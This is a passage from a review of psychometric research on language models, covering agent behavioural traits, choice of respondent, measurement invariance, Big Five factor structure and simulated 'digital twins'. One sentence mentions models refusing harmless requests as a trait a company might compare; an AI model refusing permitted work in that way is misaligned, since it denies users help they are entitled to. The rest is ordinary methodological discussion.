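Checking such scores with AI judges alone can be misleading. On Responsiveness, the self-ratings correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's, so researchers without human raters would have concluded that this scale worked fairly well.

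### Starting from what agents do

If self-ratings are uninformative, researchers can derive traits from behaviour instead. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, do this with AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. They collected 345,667 records of agents at work from 21 public benchmarks, then analysed a balanced sample of 27,803 from 80 models. The tasks included programming, research and customer service.

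They calculated 318 features from each record. Of these, 211 described the agent's actions, such as how often it planned or how likely it was to plan after checking a result, and were calculated from labels that a language model gave each step. The other 107 described the agent's writing, such as how often it used "we" or "please", and came from LIWC-22, a program psychologists use to analyse human text.

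An agent's behaviour also depends on its task and on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Zhao and colleagues estimated the average effect of each task and harness and subtracted it. They then kept a feature only if it passed three tests:

1. It gave similar results in two random halves of a model's records on the same type of task (179 features passed).
2. Models that scored high on it in one type of task also tended to score high in others (118 remained).
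3. At least 10% of its remaining variation was between models, not between records from the same model (79 remained).

These tests address the common objection that models' behaviour changes too much with the situation for them to have traits. At least some tendencies carry over from one type of task to another.

Factor analysis of the 79 features produced two factors for actions and four for writing. On the action factors, a "planful" agent often states its next step, and a "deliberate" one analyses its observations before acting. On the writing factors, a "talkative" agent writes in full sentences, and a "responsible" one uses words such as "we" and "thanks". An "energetic" agent narrates its work with phrases such as "let me check", and an "absolutist" one often uses words such as "never" and "all". When Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different type of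 task each time, both action factors reappeared almost unchanged. The writing factors were less stable, and their number varied from three to six.

The factors had almost no relation to the models' Big Five scores. The average absolute correlation was .11, and none was significant after correction. Zhao and colleagues expected energetic agents to report more extraversion, but the correlation was only .07. They note that in people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at about .30.

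Part of this gap may come from the names of the factors. An agent that writes "let me check" is describing its work, which has little to do with enjoying company. Using "we" and "please" is at most a small part of agreeableness. The low correlations show that Big Five scores don't predict these writing habits, but the scores may still predict friendlier or more cooperative behaviour.

The action factors have a different weakness, because the labels they depend on may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked the labelling model's labels against a person's for 56 steps. Agreement was .30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was only .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning, the two labels on which the action factors mainly depend. A labelling model can make the same mistakes every time, so stable factors don't show that the labels are right. The records may also contain more of some models' reasoning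 than of others'. OpenAI usually withholds its models' full reasoning, which might help explain why almost all of them scored below average on planning.

### What a small population of models can show

Factor analysis normally needs many more respondents than items, and there are few distinct language models. Contreras's 240 statements form 28,680 pairs. Even if the statements were unrelated, about 1,400 pairs would correlate beyond ±.40 by chance in a sample of 25 models. Running every model 30 times doesn't solve this, because any chance pattern among the 25 models will reappear in every run. The near-perfect match between the two halves of the runs is therefore weak evidence that new models would show the same factors.

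Contreras also ran a better test, which left out one developer's models at a time. Most factors still appeared, but the similarity for Verbosity fell to .611 without OpenAI's four models. Verbosity was the only factor on which self-ratings showed much relation to behaviour, so that relation may depend on which models are in the sample.

The number of factors was also partly a matter of judgement. Contreras had planned to use a standard method that compares the data with random data, but it gave 19 factors, many of them small, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. The five-factor model fitted the other half of the runs poorly, with a CFI of .528 when each item belonged to only one factor and .646 when items could load on several. Human personality questionnaires often miss the usual cut-offs too, but without human data on Contreras's questionnaire, we can't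 tell how much of the misfit comes from the test itself.

The models in a sample also come from a particular period. In Zhao and colleagues' data, newer models scored much lower on the "responsible" factor (r = −.68 with release date) and higher on planning (r = .42). Some of these factors may partly reflect changes in developers' training methods over a few years. The Big Five would be much less useful if people born five years apart differed that much.

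The choice of items or features limits the results as well, since factor analysis can't find a dimension that the data don't cover. The three studies cover values, self-descriptions and work on tasks, so their different factors are not surprising. Researchers have not yet shown how these sets of factors relate. The samples in Contreras and in Zhao and colleagues share at least ten models, which would allow a first comparison.

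These constructs also depend on human psychology more than they may seem to. Ye and colleagues used language models to name values in ordinary human words, and Zhao and colleagues used word categories developed for human writing. Human concepts shaped what the researchers could find, as they did with the early chimpanzee questionnaire.

### Bringing people back into the comparison

A construct derived only from models can't show whether a model is more cautious or talkative than a person. This doesn't matter for some purposes. For example, a company choosing between two models may only need to know which one refuses more harmless requests. Constructs derived from models also don't settle whether human constructs apply to models. Models could differ mainly in verbosity and caution and still differ in agreeableness in the human sense.

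Cross-cultural psychologists deal with this by giving local tests to other groups, as they did with the Chinese inventory. Researchers could likewise give people the tests made for models. Human tutors or customer-service staff could rate themselves on most of Contreras's items, with small changes in wording, and answer the same 20 requests. Raters who didn't know which answers came from people could then judge the answers from both groups. This would show whether guardedness or verbosity has the same structure in people and models, and whether people describe their own behaviour more accurately than models do.

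## Who counts as a respondent, and why invariance is hard to test

When people take a test, each person is one respondent, but it is much less clear what counts as one respondent when a language model takes it. This matters because factor analysis uses differences between respondents to measure whether those who score high on one item also tend to score high on another. A researcher who gives GPT-4 a questionnaire 400 times has 400 rows of data, but they could come from 400 respondents or from one respondent answering 400 times.

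Peereboom and colleagues describe two ways to see a language model. It could be like a population, because it learned from text by many people and draws its answers from what it learned. Or it could be like a single average person, in which case researchers can't use it to validate a test, because validation requires a group.

### Four candidates for one respondent

One candidate for the respondent is the model's weights. A difference in extraversion would then mean that one model is more outgoing than another across everything they write. Such a difference is hard to establish because the same weights can produce a shy character or a boastful one. Even without a detailed persona, the task can affect the personality a model appears to have. Song, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Multiple Personalities in Large Language Models with External Evaluation*, had four chat models write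 social media posts and replies to other people's posts. A classifier trained on human writing assigned the models different Myers-Briggs types (from a system of 16 personality types) for posts and for replies, while people's types stayed consistent.

The default assistant, the character that answers when nobody has given the model a persona, is a narrower candidate for the respondent. If it is the respondent, a difference in extraversion would mean that one company's assistant is chattier with ordinary users than another's. This is probably the comparison most users care about.

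If respondents are prompted personas, a difference in extraversion is a difference between two characters that one model can play, such as a shy librarian and a party planner.

The last candidate is a single sampled conversation. A difference in extraversion would then mean that a model was more outgoing in one conversation than in another that began with the same prompt, which in a person we would probably call a difference in mood.

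Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask which part of an AI system, if any, has a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider most of these candidates and the hardware. The hardware is a poor choice because data centres in different states may process successive parts of one conversation, and one chip may process many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona belonging to a model as a whole.

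Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, objects that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for anything to persist through it. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward much more than the transcript. After reading 100 words or word fragments, Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 separate links to its earlier internal states as it processes the next one. These links make it more reasonable to treat a conversation as one respondent, but they don't show that the model's level of extraversion stays the same throughout.

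Psychologists need to choose a respondent before they collect data, but they can do so without settling where the mind is. Sühr and colleagues accept that different choices may suit different purposes, but they object to making the choice ad hoc, because a test has to be calibrated on a defined population.

### One model, two items and two answers

A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose two items each have a loading of 1 on extraversion, and their errors are independent, with a variance of 0.1. The correlation between the items is

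correlation = trait variance / (trait variance + error variance)

A researcher gives a model both items 400 times with the same prompt. If the model is equally extraverted every time, the trait variance is 0, and so is the expected correlation (0 / 0.1).

The researcher then adds persona prompts, half describing extreme introverts (trait level 1) and half describing extreme extraverts (trait level 5). The trait variance is now 4, and the correlation is 4 / 4.1, or .98.

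The model, the items and the loadings are the same in both cases, but factor analysis would find no extraversion factor in the first data set and a nearly perfect one in the second. The researcher can estimate the loadings only from the second data set. If the trait doesn't vary, items with loadings of 0 and 1 can produce identical data, so the researcher can't test metric invariance.

Researchers can make a model's answers more random by raising its temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. But this mostly adds error rather than trait variance, and sometimes it adds little of either. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave three models a revised version of the BFI without assigning them personas. The answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures.

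### Four designs for creating variation

Researchers get the variation they need in four main ways. Three appeared in earlier sections: repeated runs of one model, persona prompts, and samples of many models. Zierahn and colleagues also treat each model as an individual when they ask whether Big Five tests capture differences between models.

The fourth design creates "digital twins" of real people. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses data from 272 people who completed seven questionnaires. The prompt contains one person's answers to one questionnaire, and the model answers the other six as that person. The researchers repeat this with each questionnaire in the prompt and compare the resulting correlations among 16 subscales with the human ones. Liu and colleagues' study of 816 people in China used much the same design.

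| Design | Source of variance | Sample size | What a result could show | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Randomness in one model's answers | Hundreds of runs, with no real limit | Whether answers to different items rise and fall together from run to run | The trait may not vary between runs |
| Persona prompts | Descriptions of characters | About 100 to 1,250 so far | Whether the model portrays characters whose traits go together as people's do | The researcher creates the differences |
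| Many models | Differences in training and design | Usually 10 to 80 models | Whether models differ from one another along human dimensions | The models are few and often related |
| Digital twins | Real people's answers | One twin per person, such as 272 or 816 | Whether the model can infer a person's other answers | The differences belong to the people |

The design with many models, the only one that directly tests differences between the models themselves, has the smallest samples.

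The same item may also mean different things to two personas of one model. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) gave a model liberal and conservative personas and found that they rearranged its internal representations of concepts. The researchers then steered the model along one concept and measured how its ratings on other concepts changed. Each persona's own arrangement predicted these changes better (correlations of .59 and .74) than the opposite persona's did (.44 and .57). Researchers may therefore need to test invariance between a model's personas before comparing those personas with people.

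Results can also depend on the prompt format. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tested personas on multiple-choice questions with correct answers and found that changing the prompts could lead to entirely different conclusions. Personality items have no correct answers, so the size of the problem may differ for them.

### Obstacles to testing invariance

**Some items have no variance.** If every respondent gives the same answer to an item, its correlation with other items is undefined. GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every item about sadistic cruelty in all 401 of Peereboom and colleagues' runs. It also gave constant answers to some items on a HEXACO test, so the researchers had to leave it out of the factor analysis. Factor analysis therefore can't be used to study a perfectly consistent respondent. Researchers can drop the constant items, but then they are no longer testing the original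 questionnaire.

**Some answers are missing.** Contreras cites research by Xie and colleagues in which major models refused to answer nearly 30% of the items on standard human scales. In Plisiecki and colleagues' study of 50 models, only two gave valid answers to every item on a coping questionnaire. With two respondents, any two items that vary will correlate at exactly 1 or −1, so that questionnaire's factor structure is meaningless. It was one of 45 questionnaires, so it probably had little effect on the study's overall result.

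**There are too few models for the number of items.** This weakened Contreras's study and affects the study of 50 models, which used a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. When models did not outnumber items, Plisiecki and colleagues used principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. Principal component analysis can still summarise the data, but it doesn't separate what items share from the error in each item.

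**The models are not independent.** Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built from very few base models. Suppose a sample of 50 models consists of ten families of five, and scores within a family correlate at .5. For estimating an average, the sample is worth only about 17 unrelated models:

50 / (1 + 4 × .5) = 16.7

Related models can still differ greatly. On the main dimension in Plisiecki and colleagues' data, the 50 models scored from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Researchers therefore need to measure how similar related models are instead of assuming they are alike.

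Models may already know the questionnaires used to test them, because published questionnaires are in the text they learn from. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires, including the BFI. When asked which trait or value each item measured, the models scored .94 on average, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about .2 on the BFI. When GPT-5 was told what score to aim for on an item, it missed by 0.1 of a point on average, compared with at least 1.7 for random answers. A model with these abilities could produce a textbook factor structure just by recognising which items belong together.

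Some of this evidence, which Han and colleagues consider strong evidence of contamination, has a simpler explanation. Anyone who knows what extraversion means can see that "is talkative" measures it, even if they have never seen the BFI. When Han and colleagues gave models only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models produced items that were on average no closer to the real ones than a general definition of the trait was. There is better evidence that GPT-5 has memorized the tests, since it correctly filled in the missing keyword for 79% of the items, compared with an average of 39% for all models. The study doesn't show that models use this knowledge when nobody asks them to.

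Earlier answers can influence later ones. The factor model assumes that answers correlate only because of the trait. If a researcher puts the whole questionnaire in one conversation, a language model can give answers that match its previous ones, which creates correlations even without the trait. Separate conversations, like those in Petrov and colleagues' study, avoid this. But people usually answer a questionnaire in one sitting and remember some of their answers, so a shared conversation is closer to the human procedure.

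**Models often fail the first step of invariance testing.** When Peereboom and colleagues fitted the human factor model to GPT-3.5's answers, some of the estimated correlations between factors were above 1, which is impossible. For GPT-4, the calculation never reached a solution. The researchers therefore could not compare the models' loadings and intercepts with people's. Saying that a questionnaire "is not invariant" for models often means only that it failed at this stage, which leaves the size of any differences in intercepts unknown.

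### How much one model's answers vary

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on variation within models. They used their test suite, PERSIST, to collect over two million answers to the BFI and a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They tested 29 models, ranging from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters where the size is known. For most experiments, they set the temperature to 0, so that models gave their most likely answer each time, and asked the items one by one in a single conversation. They tried 250 random orders of the items and 100 paraphrases of each item.

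Their main measure was the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same item across runs. Changing only the order of the items shifted trait scores, and even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

| Change | Effect on variation in answers to the same item |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Less variation |
| Paraphrased items, compared with reordered ones | More in the 4 models with at least 50 billion parameters, no significant change in 19 smaller ones |
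| Earlier answers visible | Less in the 4 larger models, much more in the 19 smaller ones |
| Reasoning before answering | Generally more variation |
| Buddhist monk or teacher persona | Less variation |
| Persona with schizophrenia | More variation |
| Antisocial persona | No significant change |
| Items reworded to suit language models | No significant change |

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour. That seems too strong. If a model gives the same answer in nine runs out of ten and an answer one point higher in the tenth, the standard deviation is already 0.3. People also sometimes change their answers, and the study did not have people retake the questionnaires in different orders. The study's abstract also says that misaligned personas made answers more variable, but the increase was statistically significant for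 only one of the two personas.

The instability was about as large when the researchers reworded items about human feelings and experiences, for example by replacing "is depressed, blue" with "focuses on negative aspects". Such items therefore can't be the only cause of the instability.

The order of the items mattered only when models could see their earlier answers, so asking each item in a separate conversation would remove that problem. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *CAPE* that the effect of order depended on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had stable profiles whatever the order, as people do, but the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed significantly, especially when items for the same trait came one after another. Unlike Tosato and colleagues, they found that seeing earlier answers made models more consistent overall. The two studies measured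 consistency differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

For factor analysis, the size of this variation matters less than how it compares with the differences between respondents. A standard deviation of 0.3 is a variance of about 0.1, the same as the error in the two-item example. This error would hardly matter in a sample of models with a trait variance of 4, but if the trait variance were 0.1, the two items would correlate at only .50.

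### Structure between people and within one person

The Big Five describes how people differ from one another, and the same pattern need not appear when one person's answers change over time. For example, people who type fast usually make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice, but each of them makes more mistakes when trying to type faster than usual. Speed and mistakes are negatively correlated between people and positively correlated within each person.

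The same could be true of personality. Talkative people tend to be energetic, but that doesn't show whether a particular person talks more on days when she has more energy. To find out, a psychologist would have to question her on many days.

If a model is one respondent, repeated runs show only how that respondent's answers vary. Comparing the factor structure of those answers with the Big Five is then like comparing one person's day-to-day changes with the differences between thousands of people. A fairer comparison would be with one person who answered the questionnaire hundreds of times, and that person's answers might not show the Big Five either.

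Peereboom and colleagues recognise that their method might fail if a model is like an individual. They reply that honesty-humility should still correlate negatively with traits such as sadistic cruelty, as it does in people, whereas the correlation was positive for GPT-3.5. But that expectation comes from differences between people and may not hold within one respondent. More usefully, they suggest that future research measure how much of the variance is between respondents and how much is within them.

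Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did something similar with ratings of words. Ten models rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is, and repeated every rating five times. A statistical model divided each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + error

The word term is what the models agree on, such as one word being more pleasant than another. The model term is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The model × word term is the part specific to how one model rates one word, and the error is the variation between repeats.

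Agreement about words explained 32.1% of the variance on average, and the model × word term explained 16.9%. The model × word share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how strongly a word suggests a gender. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on other scales than from other models' unusual ratings. This is good evidence that models differ in stable ways, beyond random variation or a preference for high numbers, so it makes sense to treat them as separate respondents. But rating words is not the same as having a personality, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences affect what models do in other tasks.

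### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose a researcher gives GPT-4 an extraversion test 100 times and finds no extraversion factor. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The test is bad. GPT-4 has the trait, but items about parties don't measure it.
- The trait is absent. Nothing in GPT-4 corresponds to extraversion, so no set of items would measure it.
- The researcher chose the wrong respondent. GPT-4 has a stable level of extraversion, which would show up only in a comparison with other models.

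All three can produce the same data. Sühr and colleagues give two explanations for a failure of invariance, a flawed test or a different construct. Both assume that the researcher has correctly identified the groups and their members, which is uncertain for models.

Persona prompts don't remove the ambiguity. Sühr and colleagues (2023) used personas with lines such as "I love to hike" and did not find the Big Five structure. The models may not organise traits as people do, or the personas may have included too little information about personality for the traits to vary. Petrov and colleagues had the same difficulty with their demographic profiles.

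To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary the items, the respondents and the prompts independently. They could give many models both the original items and reworded ones, using several prompts and repeating each run. If the factor appeared only with reworded items, the original test was probably at fault. If it appeared between models but not between runs of the same model, the problem was the choice of respondent. If it never appeared, and observers also found no consistent differences in how outgoing the models were, the trait would probably be absent. Some people would also have to answer repeatedly, to allow a comparison of variation within models and within people.

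## Whether model answers reproduce the human factor structure

The items on a Big Five test fall into five groups based on people's answers, one for each trait. If language models' answers produce the same groups, the test passes the configural step of invariance testing. Tests have mostly failed this step when models answered for themselves, but have often passed it when models simulated particular people.

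### The first factor analyses

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, a revised version of the BFI with 12 items for each trait. Each model answered as 100 characters, such as a vegan with a marketing job who did yoga every day and meditated a lot. Each model did this twice, once with every item in a separate conversation and once with the whole questionnaire in a single conversation.

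The researchers first ran a principal component analysis with five components to see which items grouped together. In people, the 12 items for a trait load mainly on one component, and the reverse-keyed items have the opposite sign. No model's answers showed this pattern. GPT-4's came closest, partly separating forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items. When the researchers removed the characters and varied only the first answer, Llama 2's answers formed two groups instead of five.

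They then used confirmatory factor analysis to measure how well the human structure fitted the answers. The table shows the results for answers from a single conversation. For every model, the structure fitted these slightly or much better than answers from separate conversations.

| Respondents | Average alpha | CFI, one trait at a time | CFI, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .87 | .79 | .71 |
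| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .58 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .36 |
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 | .32 |

GPT-4's answers fit the factor model about as well as people's when the analysis covered one trait at a time. The fit was much worse when the analysis covered all five traits together. GPT-4 therefore seems to have answered the items for each trait about as coherently as people do, but without distinguishing between the traits.

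The size of the gap between .58 and .71 is uncertain because the human figure comes from a different, 50-item inventory. The model samples also had only 100 respondents for 60 items, and at that size χ² tends to be too high even when the factor model is correct, which lowers the CFI. The researchers recorded any refusal as a 3, the middle of the scale, which probably weakened some correlations.

In the same study, dividing each trait into three narrower ones, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, raised the human CFI to .90 but lowered GPT-4's to .55. This result is hard to interpret, because three factors that are free to correlate can reproduce any pattern that one factor can, so GPT-4's fit shouldn't have fallen that far. The analysis may have kept the factors uncorrelated, or the calculation may not have found the best solution.

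The Llama 2 results show why reliability doesn't establish structure. Llama 2 had the highest alpha, .94, which for 12 items implies an average correlation between items of roughly .57. But a single trait explained the pattern of those correlations very poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports human-like alphas, averaging .79 to .86, when 11 newer models answered the BFI with personas. When the researchers varied parameter settings instead, GPT-4o mini's alphas were about 0 because its answers to each item hardly varied.

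### A test with its own human sample

Peereboom and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the same two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and to three GPT models. Each model answered about 400 times, without being assigned a persona. One questionnaire was a 60-item HEXACO test. The other had 42 items on four dark traits: successful psychopathy, grandiose entitlement, sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage.

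The human HEXACO model gave no usable solution for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the researchers looked for whatever factors the answers contained. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so the direction of an item's wording seems to have mattered more than the trait it measured. GPT-4 also had two factors whose items all came from one trait, either honesty-humility or emotionality, but each had very few items. The researchers repeated the analysis at ten temperature settings and still found no sensible structure.

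Before a factor analysis, researchers usually check whether the items share enough variance for factors to exist. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers about dark traits failed this check, although people's answers passed it, so the models' answers weren't suitable for factor analysis.

Average scores did not reveal these problems. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, which a researcher might have reported as a safety concern. GPT-4's honesty-humility scores correlated negatively with the dark traits, as in people, though mostly more weakly (−.22 to −.24, compared with −.33 to −.57). Many researchers would have counted these correlations as evidence of validity.

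*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, reports that adding detailed scenarios to personality tests produced sensible correlations between traits, such as a strong negative correlation between agreeableness and dark traits. Scenarios may well be better test items, but sensible correlations alone don't establish that a model's answers have the human factor structure. GPT-4's results show that traits can correlate in the expected direction even when the items don't form the expected groups.

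Because Peereboom and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same model, their study can't show whether models differ from one another along human lines.

### Human data also miss the cut-offs

The human answers in Peereboom and colleagues' study didn't fit the HEXACO model well either. Their CFI was .75, far below the usual threshold of .95, and they suggested seven factors instead of six. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that human data fail these tests so often, especially across populations, that using the tests to judge a model's simulated personalities is "trivial and irrelevant". A simulation is unlikely to resemble people more closely than groups of people resemble one another.

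Models shouldn't be held to a threshold that people miss, but their factor structure can still be compared with the human one. In their position paper calling for AI-specific tests, Sühr and colleagues use the human result as the standard, asking whether the Big Five explain the variance in models' answers as well as they do in people's. By that standard, the GPT models did much worse than people on the HEXACO test. Most items in the human sample grouped with others from the same trait despite the low CFI, whereas the groups in the models' answers were mostly arbitrary.

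The factors in human answers are also more stable than one would expect from their CFIs. Milano and Marocco split human samples into random halves and ran the same exploratory analysis on each half. The average similarity between matching factors was .988 on 20 Big Five items and .984 on the BFI-2.

A low CFI in human data is compatible with five factors that reappear almost unchanged, because the CFI and the similarity measure measure different things. The confirmatory model ties "is full of energy" to one factor, so the CFI falls if the item depends a little on conscientiousness as well as extraversion. The similarity measure only compares the loadings in the two samples, so a small extra loading that appears in both doesn't reduce the match. People from different countries would probably match less closely than two halves of one sample. Still, the early models showed no comparable five-factor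 structure.

### Models answering for themselves

*Personality Without Persons?*, published in July 2026, provides the strongest current evidence on models as respondents. Zierahn and colleagues first assessed whether the items in five Big Five inventories were suitable for describing language models. They found that items written for people were unsuitable, though items adapted for models could be suitable. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

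Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the Big Five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least .92, whereas in people the Big Five traits correlate only weakly with each other.

The number of models makes this result much more convincing than earlier ones. Even if scores within a family correlated at .5, the sample would estimate an average about as precisely as 80 unrelated models would, many more than the 25 in Contreras's study. Unsuitable items are also a less likely explanation than in older studies, because the researchers checked for them before choosing an inventory.

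Plisiecki and colleagues found large differences between 50 models. This can be consistent with the figure of 3%, which is a share of the total variation and so can be small when other sources of variation are large. More importantly, in both studies the differences between models mostly don't follow the separate traits in human questionnaires.

If nearly all the models gave similar, desirable answers, that would help explain why they differed so little, but not why four traits correlated so strongly that they merged. A narrow range of scores usually makes correlations weaker.

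Training is a more likely explanation. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning appeared to shift scores towards socially desirable traits. If tuning makes a model's answers more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, scores on these traits will be correlated across models that have had different amounts or kinds of tuning. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that models' Big Five scores don't measure a construct equivalent to human personality. Their results rule out reading the five scores as five separate traits of a model, although the traits could have merged for more than one reason.

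### Digital twins of real people

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested models that answered as specific people. Their main data came from a survey of 2,058 Americans who had taken the 44-item BFI. Four recent models were given information about each person and answered the BFI as that person. Zhang and Ma tried seven kinds of information, from demographics alone to nearly all of the person's other survey answers.

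One study used network analysis instead of factor analysis. In a network of test items, a line connects two items whose answers still correlate after accounting for all the other items. An algorithm then groups closely connected items. For configural invariance, the items must form the same groups for people and their language-model twins. For metric invariance, each item must also have a similar network loading in both, which is the total strength of its connections to other items in its group.

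Zhang and Ma chose the network method partly because twins' answers vary less than people's, which they think would automatically make scalar and strict invariance fail in a factor model. This is only partly right. A factor model allows one group to vary less on a trait, so a narrower range of trait levels need not change the intercepts. The intercepts would change if twins answered closer to the middle of the scale than people with the same trait level, but the loadings would then usually change too. The network method also doesn't test intercepts, so even complete success wouldn't have let researchers compare average trait levels between people and twins.

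The five expected groups appeared in 15 of 28 comparisons. Google's Gemma 4 31B reproduced them with all seven kinds of information, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with four, DeepSeek V4-Flash with three and Qwen 3.5 Plus with one. In most of the other comparisons, the researchers could recover the five groups by removing some items. They counted this as partial success, but their rules were lenient and let them remove up to half of the items for a trait.

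No comparison reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different network loadings in people and their simulated twins, most often on neuroticism and openness. The twins' loadings were often stronger, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that simulated people exaggerate the relations between scales. A person and their twin could have the same openness score even though the items behind it were connected differently.

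Gemma's twins produced the five groups even when given only demographic information, although such twins predicted people's individual answers less well than twins with more relevant information. The model may have produced the groups by answering items with related meanings consistently, especially because the prompt presented the items together. Finding the right groups is therefore weak evidence that a twin has captured the personality of the person it represents.

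Zhang and Ma repeated the test with 702 people who had taken a different 60-item Big Five inventory. This time the people's own answers didn't separate cleanly into five groups, because some agreeableness, openness and neuroticism items grouped together. All the comparisons reached partial metric invariance, with fewer than half of the items loading differently. The twins may have done better on this inventory, but the smaller sample also made differences harder to detect.

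The researchers also tried using data from some of the people to correct the twins' answers. Adjusting each item for its average error nearly eliminated the differences in average trait scores but had little effect on how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people.

### Different associations with the same words

Items might load differently for models and people because they connect the same words to different ideas. Zhang and Ma looked for such differences using word associations, in which a respondent sees a word and gives the first three words that come to mind. They compared a large collection of human associations with those of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The words shown included terms from the BFI-2, research on warmth and competence, and moral foundations theory.

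Networks built from human and model word associations shared fewer than half of their words, and people gave many words that the models did not. Groups of closely associated words overlapped only partly between the networks, though more than chance would predict. Human associations were also better than the models' at predicting separate ratings of how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word was.

These results seem less favourable than the correlation of .77 that Geng and colleagues found between the human and model tables of trait relations, but the tasks are very different. A model's answers could link bravery with loyalty, as people's do, while still producing different words from theirs when prompted with "brave". Even the human associations matched the Big Five categories only modestly, so word associations are an imperfect guide to how traits go together. Zhang and Ma also used different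 models for the word associations than for the twins, so they couldn't test whether unusual associations caused the unusual loadings.

### Respondents with numerical trait scores

The models that Milano and Marocco trained to use numerical trait scores came closer to the human factor structure. The table covers one training run of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller of their two models, and shows how closely the factors in its answers matched those in human answers. The first row gives the match between two halves of a human sample.

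| Source of answers | 20 items not used to train the responses | 60-item BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | .99 | .98 |
| Model trained to use trait scores | .84 | .80 |
| Untrained model with trait scores as numbers | .50 | .63 |
| Untrained model with trait levels in words | .46 | .61 |
| Untrained model with no trait information | .28 | .23 |

Some similarity appears even without trait information, probably because the analysis pairs up whichever factors match best. Both kinds of persona prompt produced clearly higher similarity than that, but neither came near .85, the minimum for fair similarity. The trained model nearly reached .85 on the 20 items and scored slightly lower on the BFI-2, a different inventory. The human BFI-2 answers also came from people who took the test in Czech, while the model was given it in English.

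The language model's existing knowledge was important. Milano and Marocco replaced the model with a small network that received the same trait scores and a general numerical summary of each item's meaning. The network's average similarity was only .40 on the 20 items and .28 on the BFI-2. These inputs were therefore not enough to predict how people with different traits would answer a new item.

Neuroticism remained a weak point. On the 20 items, its similarity to the human results averaged .74 for Qwen and .76 for a larger Llama model, compared with .98 between the two halves of the human sample. The trained models also tended to link all desirable qualities. Openness barely correlated with grit in 4,029 people (.08), but the correlation was .37 in the simulated respondents.

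This tendency weakens some of the evidence that the simulated traits related to other qualities as human traits do. The Big Five's correlations with grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination matched the pattern in published human results at .87 on average, but Milano and Marocco found that a simple rule, that all desirable qualities go together, matched them at .82. An analysis of all five traits at once gave better evidence. In all ten trained versions, conscientiousness was the best predictor of grit and extraversion was the best predictor of leadership, which the simple rule can't explain.

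### Questionnaires developed on simulated answers

If simulated people reproduce a questionnaire's structure, researchers could test new questionnaires on them before recruiting anyone. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) tried this in four preregistered studies, reported in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*. GPT-4o mini answered each questionnaire in the role of each of about 300 people in the UK, given only their age, gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity. The researchers used three wordings of each prompt and averaged the answers.

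Two studies tested whether the known human structure of existing questionnaires fitted simulated answers. The other two developed new questionnaires from simulated answers, then tested whether the resulting structure fitted the answers of about 300 real people. None of the questionnaires measured personality.

| Questionnaire | Items | CFI | Strictest form of invariance reached |
|---|---|---|---|
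| Awareness of climate change (existing) | 15 | .83 | None |
| Confidence with digital technology (existing) | 25 | .95 | Configural, partly metric |
| Shame and guilt about using AI (new) | 9 | .96 | Scalar |
| Anxiety about AI (new) | 13 | .94 | Scalar |

These are some of the most favourable results on invariance between people and a language model. For shame and guilt, requiring scalar invariance lowered the CFI by .011, which the researchers counted as approximate success although it was just over their limit of .010. Strict invariance failed in every case, and the amount of variation in the simulated answers always differed from that in the human answers.

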